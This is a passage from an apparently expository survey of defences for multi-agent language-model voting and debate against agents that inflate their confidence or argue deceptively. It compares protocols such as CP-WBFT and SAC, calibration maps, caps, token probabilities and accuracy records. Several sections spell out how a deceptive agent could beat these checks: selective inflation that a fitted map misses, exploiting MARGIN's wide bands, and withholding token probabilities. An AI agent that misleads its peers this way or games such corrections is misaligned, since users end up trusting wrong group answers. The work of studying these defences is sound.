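| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 56.6% → 45.5% | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% |
| Five commonsense benchmarks | Qwen3-4B | 46.7% → 34.7% | 53% → 38% | 53% → 56% |

AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions for school students, and MATH-500 is a larger set of competition problems. The HMMT-25 team differed from the others, with four GPT-5.6 Sol agents, three adversaries and no weaker honest agents.

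Averages over all seven agents understate the damage to the strong ones. On MATH-500, average accuracy fell by 11.1 points, but the strong agents lost about 21 points while the weaker honest agents gained 3. Both groups finished at 47% because the protocol pulled the agents towards the same answers. Lee and colleagues tested the open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) in three networks, and average losses on the two larger tests ranged from 2.8 to 12 points.

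More connections made the damage worse. On the 30 commonsense questions, the average loss was 54.7 points in the fully connected team but 32.4 in a network with the fewest links that met the paper's robustness condition. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, fully connected teams had been among the best because a strong agent could reach all the others directly. An adversary can use the same links to spread a false answer.

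### Why some teams lost much more than others

Part of the difference comes from how often the adversary was right, which can be calculated because the averages include the adversary. On MATH-500, it was right about 35% of the time, probably because the stored answers were more related to the questions than the description suggests. On AIME 2025, it was never right, and the honest agents also finished at 0%, as they would if the adversary's answer had won every time.

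On MATH-500, however, the honest agents finished at 47%, above the adversary's 35%, so they kept some right answers. A plausible reason is that some honest agents also reported 1.0 and so never switched. The small models in Bertalanič and Fortuna's tests reported maximum confidence most of the time.

If so, overconfident teams are harder to take over with a false 1.0 than well-calibrated ones. This is a weak defence, because when every agent reports 1.0, the vote becomes a count of supporters. When testing a vote, a designer should record how often honest agents report the maximum, since a planted agent will look harmless if most of them do.

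### How far to trust the rerun

The rerun had no control in which the adversary gave the same wrong answers with honest confidence, so it measures the combined effect of the wrong answers and the false confidence. The procedure above separates the two effects. The published results compare the two protocols with each other but not with a plain majority vote on the first answers.

The HMMT-25 result partly makes up for this. All four honest agents answered every question correctly before they communicated, so a plain majority vote on the first answers would have gone four to three in their favor each time and scored 100%. CP-WBFT reduced the honest agents' accuracy to 10%, which wrong answers alone can't explain. SAC finished at 93%, also slightly worse than the plain vote.

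Lee and colleagues were testing a rival to their own protocol under conditions they chose. Several of the tests were also small. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a measured accuracy of 10% is compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 27%. In one set of 30 mathematics problems, replacing the two weaker honest agents with two more adversaries raised CP-WBFT's group accuracy from 33.3% to 60.0% in a fully connected team. More adversaries should not help, so the increase may be due to chance, or the adversaries may have split their votes among different wrong answers.

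They also tested only one adversarial behaviour, an agent that repeats a stored answer with a confidence of 1.0. An adversary that adapts to the other agents could do more harm, while an ordinary agent that inflates its confidence but tries to answer correctly would do less. The size of the loss in a real system is therefore uncertain, but its direction is not in much doubt, because the same failure follows from CP-WBFT's rules alone in the seven-agent example above.

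### Letting each receiver judge the answers

SAC never uses the confidence that an agent reports about itself. In each round, every agent does the following:

1. It receives its neighbours' answers and scores each one from 0 to 1. The prompt tells it to solve the problem itself first, and then to evaluate the proposed answer. It also scores its own answer.
2. It discards the lowest-scored answers, up to a number *F* that the designer sets. The tests used *F* = 3.
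3. It sees the remaining answers with their scores and revises its own. The prompt tells it to prefer higher-scored answers but to keep its current one if it believes it is correct.

An adversary can still send a wrong answer, but it can't attach a number that the receiver will believe. The protocol needs a well-connected network. However the agents are divided into two groups, at least one agent must have *F* + 1 neighbours outside its own group. A fully connected team of seven meets this condition for *F* = 3, but not for a larger *F*.

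SAC mostly preserved the strong agents' accuracy, as the table shows. On MATH-500, it also raised the weaker honest agents' accuracy from 42% to 55% in the fully connected team. With nine agents, including one adversary, SAC's average accuracy changed by −2.2 to +3.0 points depending on the network, while CP-WBFT's fell by 12.6 to 32.3 points.

These gains depend on receivers being able to judge the answers. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent may give low scores to its neighbours' correct answers, discard them and remain wrong. Honest overconfidence therefore affects how an agent scores others instead of how it scores itself. The risk is greatest on hard questions, because a receiver that can't solve the problem has little basis for scoring a solution.

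The results can also depend on when the protocol stops. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the accuracy of the strong agents in the network with the fewest links fell from 79.6% to 65.3% after one round. It then alternately rose and fell from round to round, reaching 67.2% after the fifth and 75.0% after the sixth, when the experiment ended. Stopping after an odd number of rounds would have made SAC look considerably worse.

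In a fully connected team of seven, SAC also needs up to 49 scoring calls per round, or 294 over six rounds, while a simple vote needs only seven calls in total. If a designer can collect all the answers in one place, a majority vote on the first answers protects against false confidence with far fewer calls. The extra calls are worthwhile only if SAC improves on that vote, which the published tests don't establish.

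### Influence through the count and through persuasion

A stated confidence can affect a vote by increasing the answer's weight in the count or by leading other agents who see the number to change their own answers. In CP-WBFT, the protocol's rule makes agents switch answers whether or not they find the new one convincing, so Lee and colleagues' results for it are not evidence that models are persuaded by high stated confidence.

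A weighting rule limits an agent's weight in the count but not its influence on other agents' votes. Suppose four honest agents answer A with confidence 0.7, and an inflator answers B with 1.0. Under summed confidence, A wins by 2.8 to 1.0, and no report from the inflator can change the winner. But if the agents see each other's reports before voting, and two honest agents switch to B and state 0.9, B wins by 2.8 to 1.4. Capping the inflator's weight would not prevent this, because the two agents who switched give B 1.8 on their own.

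There is some evidence that displayed confidence influences other agents. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* compared debates between GPT-4o-mini and one of two open models, with and without confidence scores in the messages. Showing the scores made agreement more frequent in almost all settings. With Llama-3.1-70B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the share of debates that ended in agreement rose by about 11%. On the same test, debates with Phi-4 corrected an initial mistake in about 20% more cases.

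These agents had no incentive to misreport their confidence, and it carried useful information. When GPT-4o-mini corrected Phi-4 on MMLU, its average initial confidence was 72.5 out of 100, compared with 68.0 for Phi-4. When Phi-4 corrected GPT-4o-mini, Phi-4 averaged 81.0 and GPT-4o-mini 71.6. If models respond to gaps of this size, an agent that always reports 100 could create a much larger one. The experiment did not test this, and an agent's arguments may matter more than its reported confidence.

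*CRAwDAD* (2025) found a similar pattern in debates between two reasoning models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, about questions of cause and effect. A model was more likely to change its answer when its opponent was more confident. After switching, it was often more confident in the new answer than it had been in the old one, so an agent persuaded by an inflator may then support the inflator's answer with high confidence. Still, in 577 cases the debate corrected a wrong answer that the first speaker had given with more than 90% confidence.

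Models may also misread or ignore confidence scores, even calibrated ones. Zhu and colleagues give this as a reason for training agents to use each other's scores. But an agent that has learned to trust high scores from honest peers could be easier for an inflator to persuade. Their experiments don't test this.

### Confident language without a number

An agent can also sound certain without stating a probability. Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with misconceptions. One agent received the correct answer and explained it neutrally. Another received a false answer and argued for it forcefully and emotionally, without admitting any doubt. A judge running on the same model read both in random order, chose the one it considered correct and rated its confidence from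 1 to 5. They repeated this with five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and answers limited to between 30 and 300 words.

The researchers counted how often the judge picked the false answer, and also weighted each error by the judge's confidence. For example, if a judge gets three of ten questions wrong with a confidence of 0.8 each and the other seven right with 0.4 each, its plain error rate is 30%, but its weighted rate is 46%, because the wrong answers account for 2.4 of its 5.2 total confidence. The weighted rate is also useful for testing votes, because a group that follows a confidence-inflating agent is more dangerous if it does so with high confidence than with obvious doubt.

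Even the smaller models could write false arguments that persuaded the judge, often with high confidence. For most models, the weighted rate was lowest when answers were 90 to 120 words long. Phi-4, one of the two largest models, stayed fairly confident in its verdicts even when they were wrong.

The experiment can't show how much of this was due to the confident tone, because the true answer was always in neutral language and the false one always in forceful language. Some judges may have already believed the misconception, and there was no condition with both answers in neutral language to test for this. The agents also displayed no confidence scores, so the result supports a warning about persuasive prose but not about agents that falsely report a confidence of 1.0.

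Stan and Napoletano found similar results for groups. They placed persistent adversaries in councils of three models that could read each other's arguments for three rounds. The accuracy of plain voting fell towards chance. Methods in which a model reads the members' arguments and writes a combined answer were also vulnerable, and on one dataset the adversaries fooled them more often than they fooled plain voting. Removing confidence from the count therefore doesn't make a vote safe if a persuasive agent can speak to the others first. SAC may also be vulnerable to persuasion, since its receivers read their neighbours' answers. Lee and colleagues didn't test this, as their adversary repeated a stored response and never tried to persuade the receivers.

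To separate the two kinds of influence, a designer can run four versions of the live test, with the planted agent giving the same answers and arguments in each.

| | Count ignores confidence | Count uses confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can't see each other's confidence | Baseline | Effect of the weight alone |
| Agents see each other's confidence | Effect of persuasion alone | Both effects together |

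In each version, the designer compares the vote's accuracy when a planted agent states its honest confidence with its accuracy when that agent states 1.0. If accuracy falls only when the count uses confidence, a different weighting rule or a cap may be enough. If it also falls when agents merely see the number, the designer should hide the confidences until all agents have submitted their final answers.

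## Correcting or replacing the stated numbers

Hiding confidences until the vote limits persuasion, but a false confidence of 1.0 is still counted. A designer who wants to keep a separate confidence for each question can correct the number before it becomes a weight, cap it, or replace it with a signal that the agent doesn't write. All of these can help with honest overconfidence, but whether they help with inflation depends on how an inflating agent would respond. Zhou and colleagues point out that most calibration methods don't account for that response, because they treat a reported probability as a passive prediction.

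### One correction table for every agent

The simplest correction adjusts every agent's stated confidence with the same table. Chen and colleagues did this in ReConcile, a 2023 system that combined ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2. Each agent first answers alone, giving an explanation and a confidence from 0 to 1. The agents then discuss the question for up to three rounds, stopping early if they all agree. In each round, an agent sees the others' explanations and confidences from the previous round, with the explanations grouped by answer. Its prompt also includes a few examples in which a human explanation led one of the other agents to correct a mistake, so that it can learn what convinces them.

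After every round, the system adds up the weights behind each answer. This table turns a stated confidence *p* into a weight:

| Stated confidence | Voting weight |
|---|---|
| *p* = 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 ≤ *p* < 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 ≤ *p* < 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 < *p* < 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Otherwise | 0.1 |

The three models nearly always reported high confidence, so the table spreads out the top of the scale to let small differences affect the vote. Chen and colleagues compared the table with a majority vote and a vote weighted by raw confidence, using StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several reasoning steps, and the GSM8K word problems.

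| Vote | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 76% | 83% |
| Raw confidence | 78% | 84% |
| Recalibrated confidence | 79% | 85% |

Each test had 100 questions, so the methods differ by about one to three questions. Chen and colleagues also chose this table by comparing it with four alternatives on the same tests, which would tend to make its results look better. Other parts of ReConcile mattered more. On StrategyQA, removing confidence from both the discussion and the vote lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, while replacing the three models with three copies of ChatGPT lowered it by 6.8.

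More recent gains from weighting are about as small. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, weighting votes by raw confidence instead of taking a majority vote changed average accuracy by +1.5, +0.4 and −0.8 points for three training methods. The model that lost accuracy stated only a few distinct confidence values.

ReConcile's correction table gives a lone agent that inflates its confidence more voting power than it would have with no correction. The table keeps a reported 1.0 at full weight but cuts an honestly reported 0.7 to 0.3. When raw confidences are summed, an agent that inflates its report to 1.0 outvotes one opponent at 0.7 but loses to two. With the table it outvotes three, by 1.0 to 0.9. Against opponents who honestly report 0.6, it outvotes nine with the table and only one without it.

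Small exaggerations can also raise an agent's weight sharply at the edges of the bands. For example, moving from 0.60 to 0.61 triples it. Even if a designer lowers the weight for 1.0, an inflating agent can report whatever number gets the highest weight in the shared table. The correction also applies only to the vote count. During the discussion, the other agents see the original confidences, so a false 1.0 can still influence their answers.

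### A map fitted to each agent

A shared table that rises with confidence can make two agents count equally, but it cannot reverse which one counts for more. This is a problem when the less accurate models state the highest confidence. In *MARGIN*'s tests on BigCodeBench, a set of hard programming tasks, models that stated higher confidence on average tended to pass fewer tasks (a correlation of −0.69 across 18 models). When one model was right and another wrong, the right one was more confident only 42% of the time, counting ties as half.

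The alternative is to fit a separate map for each agent, using its past answers to questions with known answers. There are several standard methods:

- Temperature scaling divides the scores behind a model's probabilities by a constant *T*. On a two-answer question, this divides the log-odds by *T*. If an agent's 0.9 is worth 0.6, *T* is 5.4.
- Platt scaling fits two numbers, *A* and *B*, and replaces the stated confidence *s* with $1/(1+e^{-(As+B)})$.
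- Histogram binning replaces every confidence in a bin with the agent's accuracy in that bin.
- Isotonic regression also uses measured accuracies, but it doesn't allow the corrected number to fall as the stated one rises. Where accuracy falls, it merges the neighbouring groups.

In the calibration example above, the agent with ten graded answers was right on one of two at a stated confidence of 0.5, two of three at 0.6 and three of five at 0.9. Accuracy is lower at 0.9 than at 0.6, so isotonic regression merges those two groups into one with five right answers out of eight. It maps 0.5 to 0.5, and both 0.6 and 0.9 to 0.625. The agent's answers at 0.9 then get no more weight than its answers at 0.6.

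*Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* compared Platt scaling with histogram binning in debates between two models, where the more confident agent's answer won. Platt scaling gave higher accuracy in all 16 comparisons, by up to 5.5 points. Binning gives many answers the same confidence, and the system broke ties at random, which may account for part of the difference.

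If an agent always states 1.0 and is right 60% of the time, Platt scaling, binning and isotonic regression all turn its 1.0 into 0.6. Its log-odds weight becomes 0.41, so it gains nothing from constant inflation. In the earlier group of four agents at 0.7 and a weaker fifth agent that always claimed 0.99, this kind of correction would raise the accuracy of the log-odds vote from 60.0% back to 81.0%.

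Temperature scaling can fail on the same overconfident agent. A confidence of exactly 1.0 has infinite log-odds, which remain infinite when divided by the temperature of 5.4. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) fits a more flexible method, beta calibration, to each model. Beta calibration replaces *p* with $\sigma(a\ln p - b\ln(1-p) + c)$, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ and *a*, *b* and *c* are fitted numbers. It has the same problem, since a report of 1.0 stays at 1.0 whenever *b* is above zero. Trimming stated confidences of 1.0 to something like 0.99 before applying either method avoids this.

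Constant inflation also removes information that no map can restore. Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time on half of its questions and 60% on the rest. Log-odds weights based on those accuracies would be 2.20 and 0.41. If the agent always states 1.0, the map can only return its overall accuracy of 75%, which gives it a weight of 1.10 on every question. It then has too little influence on the questions it is better at and too much on the rest.

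### Inflation that the map misses

A fitted map describes how an agent reported in the past. If an agent reports honestly while the designer fits the map, then starts claiming 0.9 for answers to which it assigns 0.6, each of those answers gets the full weight of 2.20. The agent may do this on purpose, as the next section discusses, or its owner may have changed its prompt.

An agent that has already inflated its confidence can also gain voting weight by inflating it further. With the temperature of 5.4 above, a report of 0.9 becomes 0.60 and a report of 0.99 becomes 0.70, so moving from 0.9 to 0.99 roughly doubles the agent's weight, from 0.41 to 0.85.

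Selective inflation is harder to remove, because it can continue while the designer fits the map. Suppose an agent states 0.9 on 100 answers. It is honest on 90 of them, and 81 of those 90 answers are right. It inflates its confidence on the other ten, and six are right. The agent's accuracy at 0.9 is 87%, so the map turns 0.9 into 0.87, which has a weight of 1.90. The ten inflated answers should have a weight of 0.41, because 60% of them are right. More data would not correct the weight, because the agent's accuracy when it states 0.9 is in fact 87%.

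### Updating the map as answers come in

Updating the map after every graded answer shortens the time that a new inflator goes uncorrected. *MARGIN* does this with three confidence bands for each model, divided at one third and two thirds. In each band, it keeps running averages of the model's accuracy and stated confidence, and multiplies new reports by the ratio of accuracy to confidence. If accuracy in a band averages 0.60 and stated confidence 0.90, the factor is 0.67, and a new report of 0.90 becomes 0.60. In bands with few answers, the system relies more on the model's overall factor.

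Each new answer counts for 4% of the running averages, so answers from more than a few dozen questions ago have little effect. Suppose an agent in the top band has been stating 0.9 honestly, then starts stating 1.0 on answers that are right 60% of the time. Its first inflated 1.0 counts in full. After about 16 graded answers the correction has removed half of the excess over 0.6, and after 50 a claim of 1.0 counts as about 0.65.

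The faster updates mattered when the questions changed. In one test, nine models moved from easy programming problems to BigCodeBench. Expected calibration error was 66.8 points with raw confidences and 13.0 with *MARGIN*. With slower updates, where each new answer counted for only 0.5% of the averages, it was about 47. *MARGIN* also beat five other online methods in this test, but four of the five did better than *MARGIN* when all the methods started on BigCodeBench with no history.

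The corrections also improved the vote on two of three programming benchmarks. With 18 models and no history, accuracy rose from 13.9% with raw confidence weights to 27.9% on BigCodeBench, and from 87.9% to 92.3% on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. On HumanEval, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. Raw confidences left the leading answers tied on about 60% of HumanEval and MBPP tasks and 78.5% of BigCodeBench tasks, so the size of the gains depends on how the system breaks ties. The results don't show that the corrected vote beats using the strongest model alone.

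The models in these experiments had no reason to react to the correction, and *MARGIN* leaves strategic agents out of its scope. An agent that inflates its confidence could exploit the width of the bands. Suppose an agent that is right 60% of the time states 0.67 on nine answers out of ten and 1.0 on the tenth. All of these answers fall in the top band, where its average confidence is 0.70, so its correction factor is 0.85 and its claims of 1.0 count as 0.85. Narrower bands would separate the two kinds of claim, but in *MARGIN*'s tests on BigCodeBench, using ten or twenty bands raised calibration error by 2.9 to 6.9 points even without strategic agents.

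The method also needs feedback soon after the vote on whether each agent was right. When the system got this feedback only for the most confident agent, *MARGIN*'s calibration error on BigCodeBench rose by 30 to 34 points. The system had few chances to update its corrections for models it seldom chose. An honest agent that the map underrates could stay underrated for a long time in such a system.

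### A cap on any one report

A designer can cap confidence without data on the agents' past answers by treating every value above a fixed limit as the limit. With log-odds weights and a cap of 0.9, no agent's weight can exceed 2.20. Two opponents at 0.7 confidence have a combined weight of 1.69 and three have 2.54, so one agent can outweigh at most two of them. The table gives the same calculation for other caps.

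| Cap | Largest weight | Opponents at 0.7 it can outweigh | Opponents at 0.6 it can outweigh | Weight that a true 0.99 keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 1 | 3 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 2 | 5 | 48% |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 3 | 7 | 64% |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 5 | 11 | 100% |

An inflator can still get the largest weight a cap allows by stating any confidence at or above the cap. How much this matters depends on the other agents. In the group with four agents at 0.7 and an inflator that is right 60% of the time, a cap of 0.9 raises accuracy only from 60.0% to 69.1%. The inflator can no longer overrule four agents that agree, but with one ally it still beats the other three. Any cap below about 0.845 prevents this and restores the full 81.0%. If the four honest agents are at 0.6, a cap of 0.9 has no effect, because their combined weight of 1.62 is below the inflator's 2.20.

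A cap of 0.9 underweights agents whose stated 0.99 is accurate, cutting their weight from 4.60 to 2.20. If three independent agents at 0.7 all choose the other answer, the 0.99 agent still has an 89% chance of being right, but it loses the capped vote. The designer has to compare this loss with the chance that a stated 0.99 is too high. For models that mostly report confidence near the maximum, like those in the MMLU-Pro records, capping the raw numbers at 0.9 would give almost every agent the same weight, so the result would be close to a majority vote.

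A cap works better when applied after a fitted map. The map reduces the claims of agents that usually overstate their confidence, and the cap limits how much an agent can gain if it later starts inflating its confidence. Applying the cap first would discard the differences the map needs between high claims.

Some systems instead shrink all the weights by the same factor, which lowers the group's reported confidence without changing its answer. Elahi and colleagues found that adding two agents' log-odds made the group overconfident, because agents that have read each other's reasoning partly repeat the same evidence. They multiplied the total by a factor between 0 and 1, fitted on held-out questions, and the group's reported confidence became more accurate. If one agent inflates its confidence to 0.99 and an honest agent at 0.7 disagrees, the group reports 97.7% confidence in the inflator's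 answer. A factor of 0.5 lowers that to 86.7%, but the group still chooses the inflator's answer.

### Signals that the agent does not write

A token probability or a reading of the model's hidden states can replace the stated number, so that an agent gains no weight by writing 1.0 in its answer. Getting either signal requires more access to the model than getting a text reply, and its trustworthiness depends on who supplies it.

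Token probabilities are available only if the service that runs the model returns them. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* requested them with each reply, found the token that gave the final answer and converted its log-probability into a confidence. It recorded the confidence as missing if the service returned no valid data. In a live vote, the designer should not fall back on the stated number when the probabilities are missing, because an owner who wanted to inflate an agent's confidence could then withhold them. An owner who runs the model could also send false probabilities, so this defence is strongest when the designer runs the model or gets the numbers directly from an independent provider.

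Replacing stated confidence with token probabilities reduces accuracy only slightly among honest agents. In the debates from *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, after Platt scaling, each signal did better in four of the eight pairings of models and tasks, and the largest difference was 2.3 points. Elahi and colleagues' methods improved how well the system's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with both token probabilities and stated confidence.

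Token probabilities are less reliable when an agent is trying to mislead. A model usually writes its answer after its reasoning, so the answer's probability depends on that reasoning. An agent that argues for a wrong answer for several paragraphs may then give it a probability near 1. That probability would reflect how well the answer follows from the argument, not whether the argument is sound.

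Hidden-state probes need the model's weights. Zheng and colleagues averaged a Llama model's hidden states over the tokens of its answer, using one layer near the middle of the network. They reduced the 4,096 values to 256 and trained a simple classifier to predict whether the answer was right. On held-out answers, the classifier was correct about 84–85% of the time on GSM8K and 93–95% on XSTest. Its accuracy on GSM8K was 62–71% when it used only the state at the end of the question, before the model had answered. They chose the layer by comparing performance across all layers, which could make the reported accuracies somewhat too high.

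The probe version voted for the right answer on all ten questions in every network, on both tasks, outperforming the version with stated confidence. However, the two versions used different models, and the probe's job was easy because one agent was always right before the vote and the other six were always wrong. A probe that only told the agents' two models apart, without judging individual answers, could have scored just as well.

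A probe needs retraining on new graded answers whenever the model changes, and Zheng and colleagues used a different layer for each of their two models. A designer without access to an agent's internals can instead measure agreement among repeated samples, or have the receivers score the answers, as SAC does. An agent's owner can defeat the agreement measure by making the agent return the same answer every time.

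None of these results shows that the signals would remain reliable against an agent trained or prompted to mislead. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Persuasion from Within* that an agent trained to mislead a group remained effective against existing defences for multi-agent systems.

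## Weighting agents by past accuracy

A designer can also ignore stated confidence and weight each agent's vote by how often its past answers were right. An agent then cannot increase its weight by reporting a confidence of 1.0.

Stan and Napoletano compared weighting votes by stated confidence with weighting them by past accuracy, using three models that judged whether claims were true or false. The models' stated confidence averaged about 0.83, but they were right 73% of the time. Weighting by stated confidence gave 73.2% accuracy, slightly below a plain majority vote at 73.4%, while weighting by past accuracy gave 75.1%. This gain is small, and the result was not clearly better than the strongest model alone (74.4%), but all three models were honest and about equally able. The gain is much larger when one model is unreliable.

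The drawback of weighting agents by past accuracy is that each agent usually gets the same weight on every question, unless the designer keeps a separate record for each subject.

### From a record to a log-odds weight

The log-odds weight derived earlier needs each agent's true accuracy. A designer can estimate it as follows:

1. Ask every agent the same set of questions with known answers. The agents must not see each other's replies.
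2. Count each agent's right answers, $c$, and wrong answers, $d$.
3. For questions with $K$ options, give the agent the weight
$$w = \ln\frac{(K-1)(c+1)}{d+K-1}$$
4. On a new question, add up the weights behind each answer and pick the largest total. If someone later grades the question, update the counts.

The formula is the usual log-odds weight, computed after adding one imaginary right answer and $K-1$ imaginary wrong ones to each agent's record. As a result, an agent with no record gets a weight of zero, and an agent with a perfect record gets a finite weight. On two-option questions, an agent with ten right answers out of ten gets 2.40, one with six gets 0.34, and one with two gets −1.10.

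*Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) uses the same kind of count to decide whether an agent should vote at all. Each agent starts with a belief about its own accuracy and updates it after every right or wrong answer. It votes only if the probability that its accuracy exceeds 50% is above a threshold. With the same imaginary answers as above, an agent that got six out of ten right would put this probability at about 73%, so it would vote under a threshold of 0.5 and abstain under one of 0.75. Karge's guarantees assume that an agent's accuracy is fixed and that all tasks come from the same pool. Both assumptions fail if an agent chooses when to answer correctly.

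### How many graded answers a record needs

Short records give unreliable weights. An agent that is right 70% of the time should get a weight of 0.85. After 25 graded answers, its measured accuracy could easily be from 52% to 88%, which corresponds to weights from 0.08 to 1.99. After 350 answers, the range of weights narrows to 0.63 to 1.09.

To tell two agents apart, a designer needs roughly

$$n = 7.85\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

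graded answers from each, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their true accuracies. The factor 7.85 corresponds to a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

| True accuracies | Graded answers needed per agent |
|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.2 | 20 |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 29 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 79 |
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 353 |
| 0.65 and 0.6 | 1,468 |

The formula treats the two agents' errors as independent. If the agents answer the same questions and tend to fail on the same ones, fewer questions are enough to tell which agent is more accurate, because only questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison.

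Small differences in accuracy take many answers to measure, but they often matter little. In the earlier group of four agents at 0.7 and one at 0.6, correct log-odds weights gave the same 81.0% accuracy as a plain majority. A record is most useful for finding an agent that is far better or far worse than the others, and a few dozen answers can be enough for that. Keeping separate records for ten subjects takes ten times as many answers.

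### Multiplicative updating

Littlestone and Warmuth (1994), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, described a method that needs no separate test set. It learns during the vote itself, provided that someone reveals the right answer after each question:

1. Give every agent a weight of 1.
2. Add up the weights behind each answer and pick the largest total.
3. When the right answer arrives, multiply the weight of every agent that was wrong by a fixed number $\beta$ between 0 and 1, and leave the other weights alone.

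The table shows a run with three agents, two-option questions and $\beta = 0.5$. Agent C could claim certainty every time without changing anything.

| Question | Wrong agents | Weights of A, B, C before the vote | Weight on right answer | Weight on wrong answer | Weighted vote | Plain majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, C | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 2 | C | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Right | Right |
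| 3 | B, C | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | Right | Wrong |
| 4 | A | 1, 0.25, 0.125 | 0.375 | 1 | Wrong | Right |
| 5 | C | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.125 | Right | Right |
| 6 | B, C | 0.5, 0.25, 0.0625 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | Right | Wrong |

The weighted vote makes two mistakes and the majority vote makes three. On question 4, A's weight is already so high that the weighted vote gives A's wrong answer, while the majority vote is correct.

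The method comes with a guarantee. Whenever the group is wrong, the agents that gave wrong answers held at least half of the total weight. Halving their weights therefore cuts the total to at most three quarters of what it was. If $N$ agents start with a total weight of $N$ and the group makes $M$ mistakes, the total is at most $N(3/4)^M$. An agent that made $m$ mistakes still has a weight of $(1/2)^m$, which can't exceed the total. Solving for $M$ gives

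$$M \le 2.41\,(m + \log_2 N)$$

The inequality holds for every agent, including the best one. It also holds for any number of options, because a wrong answer can win only if it has at least as much weight as the right one. It holds even if agents make correlated errors, change over time or lie.

It is a loose guarantee, however. With five agents and 1,000 questions, of which the best agent gets 100 wrong, it allows the group up to 246 mistakes. Littlestone and Warmuth also analysed a version in which the group follows one agent, chosen at random with probability proportional to its weight. The expected number of mistakes is then at most

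$$\frac{m\ln(1/\beta) + \ln N}{1-\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, the limit in the same example is about 121.

Both results compare the group with its best member, but a good vote should beat that member, and multiplicative updating can prevent this. Suppose five independent agents are each right 70% of the time, so their plain majority is right 83.7% of the time. Over 1,000 questions, two of these agents will typically differ by more than ten mistakes through luck alone. If each mistake halves an agent's weight, a ten-mistake gap makes one agent weigh about a thousand times as much as the other. The group ends up following the luckiest agent, at 70% accuracy. With $\beta = 0.99$, ten extra mistakes reduce an agent's weight by only about 10%, but the group then takes much longer to discount a bad agent. Log-odds weights avoid this problem because they depend on the share of wrong answers, not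 the number.

A designer can also base the updates on how accurate an agent's probabilities were, which the next section covers.

### Weights from answers with a known key

Ai and colleagues call their version of the log-odds rule Optimal Weight. They simulated four agents with accuracies of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and gave the rule these exact accuracies instead of estimating them from graded answers. On two-option questions, the rule answered 91.4% correctly, compared with 90.3% for the best agent and 85.1% for a majority vote. With ten options, the rule scored 96.8% and the majority vote 95.5%. Knowing the accuracies matters less when there are more options, because independent agents are less likely to choose the same wrong one.

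Stan and Napoletano instead estimate reliability from real models, grading each model's record against the answer keys of standard benchmarks. Three models debate for three rounds. Each proposes an answer in the first round, and in the other two it can propose an answer, challenge another model's claim or concede to it. The weights don't depend on the text of the arguments, only on how many of a model's moves supported the right answer. About 25 graded questions were enough to fit the weights. A model that does much worse than the group's average gets a negative weight, which inverts its vote.

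The researchers then replaced one or two of the three models with adversaries. The table gives accuracy on true-or-false claims. The last column shows a version that keeps separate counts of each model's answers for true claims and for false claims.

| Adversaries | Plain majority | One reliability per model | Separate counts for each right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | 75.1% | 75.8% |
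| One of three | 57.3% | 79.4% | 81.2% |
| Two of three | 36.9% | 73.4% | 89.2% |

In one recorded vote, two adversaries with weights of −0.55 and −0.24 argued for "false". The honest model, with a weight of 1.12, briefly agreed with them before settling on "true". The system correctly chose "true" with 89% confidence, and about two thirds of the evidence came from inverting the adversaries' moves.

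The group did better with two adversaries than with none because the prompt told each adversary the right answer and instructed it to argue against that answer. About 87% of the two adversaries' opening answers on these claims were wrong, so reversing one would have been right 87% of the time, more often than any honest model. A real adversary would often not know the right answer, and one that knew about negative weights would avoid being wrong so consistently. The finding that a record of past accuracy can stop two bad agents from outvoting a good one is more likely to carry over than the 89.2%.

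Debate also weakened the defence. Against two adversaries, the version with one reliability estimate per model was right 93.3% of the time when it used only the opening answers, but roughly 73.5% when it used all three rounds. In later rounds, the adversaries persuaded the honest model to change its answer.

### Weights from answers that a model grades

Most systems that run for long do not have an answer key, so their designers let other models do the grading. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, start every agent with a credibility of 0.5 and repeat four steps:

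1. The agents answer, usually after exchanging messages.
2. A coordinator, which is also a language model, reads the answers along with the agents' credibility scores and writes the team's answer.
3. A judge model gives that answer a reward $r$ between −1 and 1, then reads the conversation and estimates how much each agent contributed.
4. Each agent's credibility is multiplied by $1 + \eta \times \text{contribution} \times r$, where $\eta$ sets the speed of learning.

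Weighting by past accuracy can work even if most agents are adversaries. When adversaries lead the team to a wrong answer, the reward is negative and the blame falls mainly on them. With $\eta = 0.5$, an adversary with a contribution of 0.4 drops from 0.5 to 0.4 after one wrong answer and to 0.05 after ten. An honest agent with a contribution of only 0.05 each time would still be at 0.39 after ten.

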